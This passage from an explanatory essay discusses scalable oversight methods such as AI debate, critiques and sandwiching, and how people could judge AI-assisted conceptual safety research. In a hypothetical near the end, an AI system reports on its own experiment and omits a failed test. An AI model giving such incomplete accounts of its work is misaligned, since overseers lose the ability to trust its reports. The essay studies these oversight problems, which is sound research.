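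A debater can win by being right only if the judge can recognise a good argument. In another test, the researchers trained Bob to say whether solutions were correct, and he learned to do it accurately. When they instead rewarded him for leading the autograder to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect the autograder was too stubborn or too inconsistent.

Leading AI companies may not yet rely on any of these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading company using any of them in production.

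### Judging conceptual research

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, such as what happens in a story or whether a program works, because researchers needed the answers to score the results. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to subjects where nobody can check the answer.

The output of conceptual research may be an argument, a definition or a new way of framing a problem, such as an account of what would show that an AI system is honest. Sandwiching works badly for this research because the experts who should give the final verdict often disagree, as the safety researchers in TASTE did over project proposals.

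Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing judges on research problems that people solved after the AI system's training data ended. This would provide an answer key for work that once lacked one. But these problems may be unusual, because evidence eventually turned up that could settle them. In 1880 a debater could have told physicists that nobody had detected the aether, but the physicists would still have had to decide how much that mattered.

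Models' judgments can be tested sooner by comparing them with reviewers' scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Twelve leading models tended to rate the proposals as sounder than the conference's reviewers had. The reviewers may sometimes have been too harsh, but a bias shared by all the models is a reason not to let one of them decide alone which proposals go forward.

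Developers could also train a system on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design better ones. Someone would still need to judge whether the new tests were better, which is the original problem. In most sciences, later work exposes mistaken judgments, but a mistaken assessment of an AI system's safety might come to light only after the system had done serious harm.

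Some of the help should carry over to conceptual work. A critic can point out a misquoted source, a missing step or a counterexample, and a judge can often check these without knowing whether the whole argument succeeds. There is much less evidence that critiques or debates help her weigh considerations that are all sound. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the further dilemma of what she should do when a system trained with such aids seems to her to be misbehaving. She may have caught a fault, or she may have failed to understand something better than her own view, and she needed the aids because she couldn't reliably tell the difference.

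### Disputes over a vague term

Some conceptual disagreements are partly about what a word means. Suppose an AI system writes a report on its own experiment and leaves out a test that failed. Alice argues that the report is dishonest, and Bob argues that it isn't, because every sentence in it is true. The judge can confirm from the system's logs that the test failed and that the system had the result before it wrote the report. But Alice and Bob may agree on both facts and still disagree about whether leaving something out is dishonest, and the judge can't settle that by checking the logs.

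The judge could still pick a winner, but her verdict would mainly show how she uses the word, or which use the better advocate persuaded her to adopt. Another judge could reasonably choose the other side. The theorems about debate don't help, because they assume the person's answer to the final question is correct. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar objection to existing methods, which assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every part.

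The debaters could still improve the question. Bob might point out that if every omission is dishonest, so is every summary. Alice might then say that she means only omissions that would change a reader's conclusion. In effect, they are looking for a reflective equilibrium, and each has an opponent to supply difficult cases. They could end up with two narrower questions, whether the report contains a false statement and whether it would mislead a reader, and agree that the answer to the first is no and the answer to the second is yes. Someone could then decide whether to rely on the report, even if nobody has settled what "dishonest" means.

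A debate can also expose an argument that works only because a word changes its meaning, as "stating" does in the argument that nobody can judge without a stated standard. A judge can check for this by trying each meaning in every premise, without having to decide which meaning is correct.

Sometimes people can't avoid using a word like "dishonest". If a contract forbids dishonest reports, somebody has to decide whether omissions count. Debaters can show the consequences of each choice, but the parties to the contract or a court will have to make it.
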